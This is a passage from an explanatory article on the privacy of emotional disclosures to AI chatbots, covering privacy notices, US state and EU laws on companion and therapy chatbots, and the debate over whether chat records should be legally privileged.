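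The argument is convincing for the people it describes but weaker for people who are mistaken about the facts. A sentence on the screen could correct those who think health-privacy law covers their chats or that typing "Delete" erases their data. Someone who learns that a chatbot has no duty of confidentiality might keep using it for everyday stress but take anything that could come up in a custody case to a therapist or lawyer. Even someone who changed nothing would better understand the trade-off.

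Whether a notice corrects a belief depends on its wording. Kwesi and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin in which people thought privacy notices were more protective than they were, because they read their own expectations into them. One student who used the warning panel said she would opt out of training, but decided to keep sharing her chats after reading the explanation, which matched ChatGPT's own. She may have found the reasons good, but a company that benefits from the data wrote them.

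To settle the dispute, researchers would have to tell some users plainly that their chats aren't protected like conversations with a therapist, tell others nothing, and compare what the two groups disclose over several weeks. Nobody seems to have done this. Meanwhile, regulators can require notices where people type that state specific facts, such as whether staff may read a chat.

Vecchione and colleagues want companies to treat emotional disclosures as a separate category of data, and to use them for advertising or training only if the user has agreed beforehand and can withdraw. That would change the default, which matters more than any warning. But companies would still need notices, because users can't meaningfully agree without knowing what they are agreeing to.

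### What the law offers

US states have moved faster than Congress to regulate companion and therapy chatbots. Their laws mostly deal with users in crisis, users mistaking chatbots for people, and false claims of expertise.

| Law | What it requires | Which worry it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| California, companion chatbots (since January 2026) | A notice that the chatbot is AI if people could mistake it for a person; a procedure for suicidal thoughts; reminders every three hours for users known to be minors | Not knowing what one is talking to; safety in a crisis |
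| New York, companion chatbots (since November 2025) | A similar procedure; a notice at the start and every three hours, for all ages | The same |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots (since May 2025) | No selling or sharing of users' messages or identifiable health information, with some exceptions; no using messages to target ads | Sale of data; advertising |
| Illinois, AI therapy (since August 2025) | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not leave it to AI | Bad advice from a machine posing as a therapist |
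| European Union, data protection | In most cases, explicit consent before using data about health or sex life; a right to a copy and to deletion | Collection, training and deletion |

Utah's law comes closest to what Kwesi and colleagues' participants wanted, but it covers only chatbots that their makers present as able to help with mental health, or that a reasonable person would see that way. It may well not protect someone who tells ChatGPT about a panic attack. The laws in California and New York do not limit what companies do with ordinary chats, though California's general privacy law gives residents some control. None of the four state laws lets users of companion chatbots choose what the chatbot remembers, which some of them ask for.

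Some proposals would also require the identity checks that many Reddit users resent. US senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 in response to families whose children came to harm. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

European law offers more of what users ask for, and regulators have enforced it. Italy, for example, fined Replika's maker. But the right to deletion has exceptions, and users have to request it from each company separately. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without asking for consent, though people could still object. This would be a step backward for users who dislike having their data used for training by default.

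### Should chatbot conversations be privileged?

None of these laws stops a court from demanding chat records. One man in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* noted that American courts generally can't force a wife to testify against her husband, but that no such rule covers an AI partner. He wondered what would happen if somebody confessed to a killing to their companion on the Nomi app.

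Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI deserve protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer. The best argument for this comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the 1996 case in which the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege in federal courts for conversations between therapists and patients. The court reasoned that therapy depends on patients speaking frankly, which they won't do if their words might be disclosed in a lawsuit. People who confide in chatbots because they can't afford a therapist arguably need the same assurance.

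Existing legal privileges are unlikely to cover conversations with chatbots, because they protect confidential conversations with particular people, such as licensed therapists. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Claude as privileged legal communications. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. Legislators would probably have to create a new privilege.

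A new privilege would also benefit the companies, since chat logs are the main evidence in lawsuits by families who say a chatbot contributed to a death. The effect on these lawsuits would depend on who holds the privilege. A therapist's privilege belongs to the patient, and after a death the patient's representative can usually waive it. If a chatbot privilege worked the same way, the Raine family could still use their son's conversations in court, but they might not be able to if the company held it. Vecchione and colleagues want protection for sensitive disclosures to come with narrow rules on preserving records, so that investigators can still find out how someone was harmed.

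A legal privilege would also not address most of users' worries, because it would limit what courts can demand but not what a company may store, read, train on or use to choose ads.
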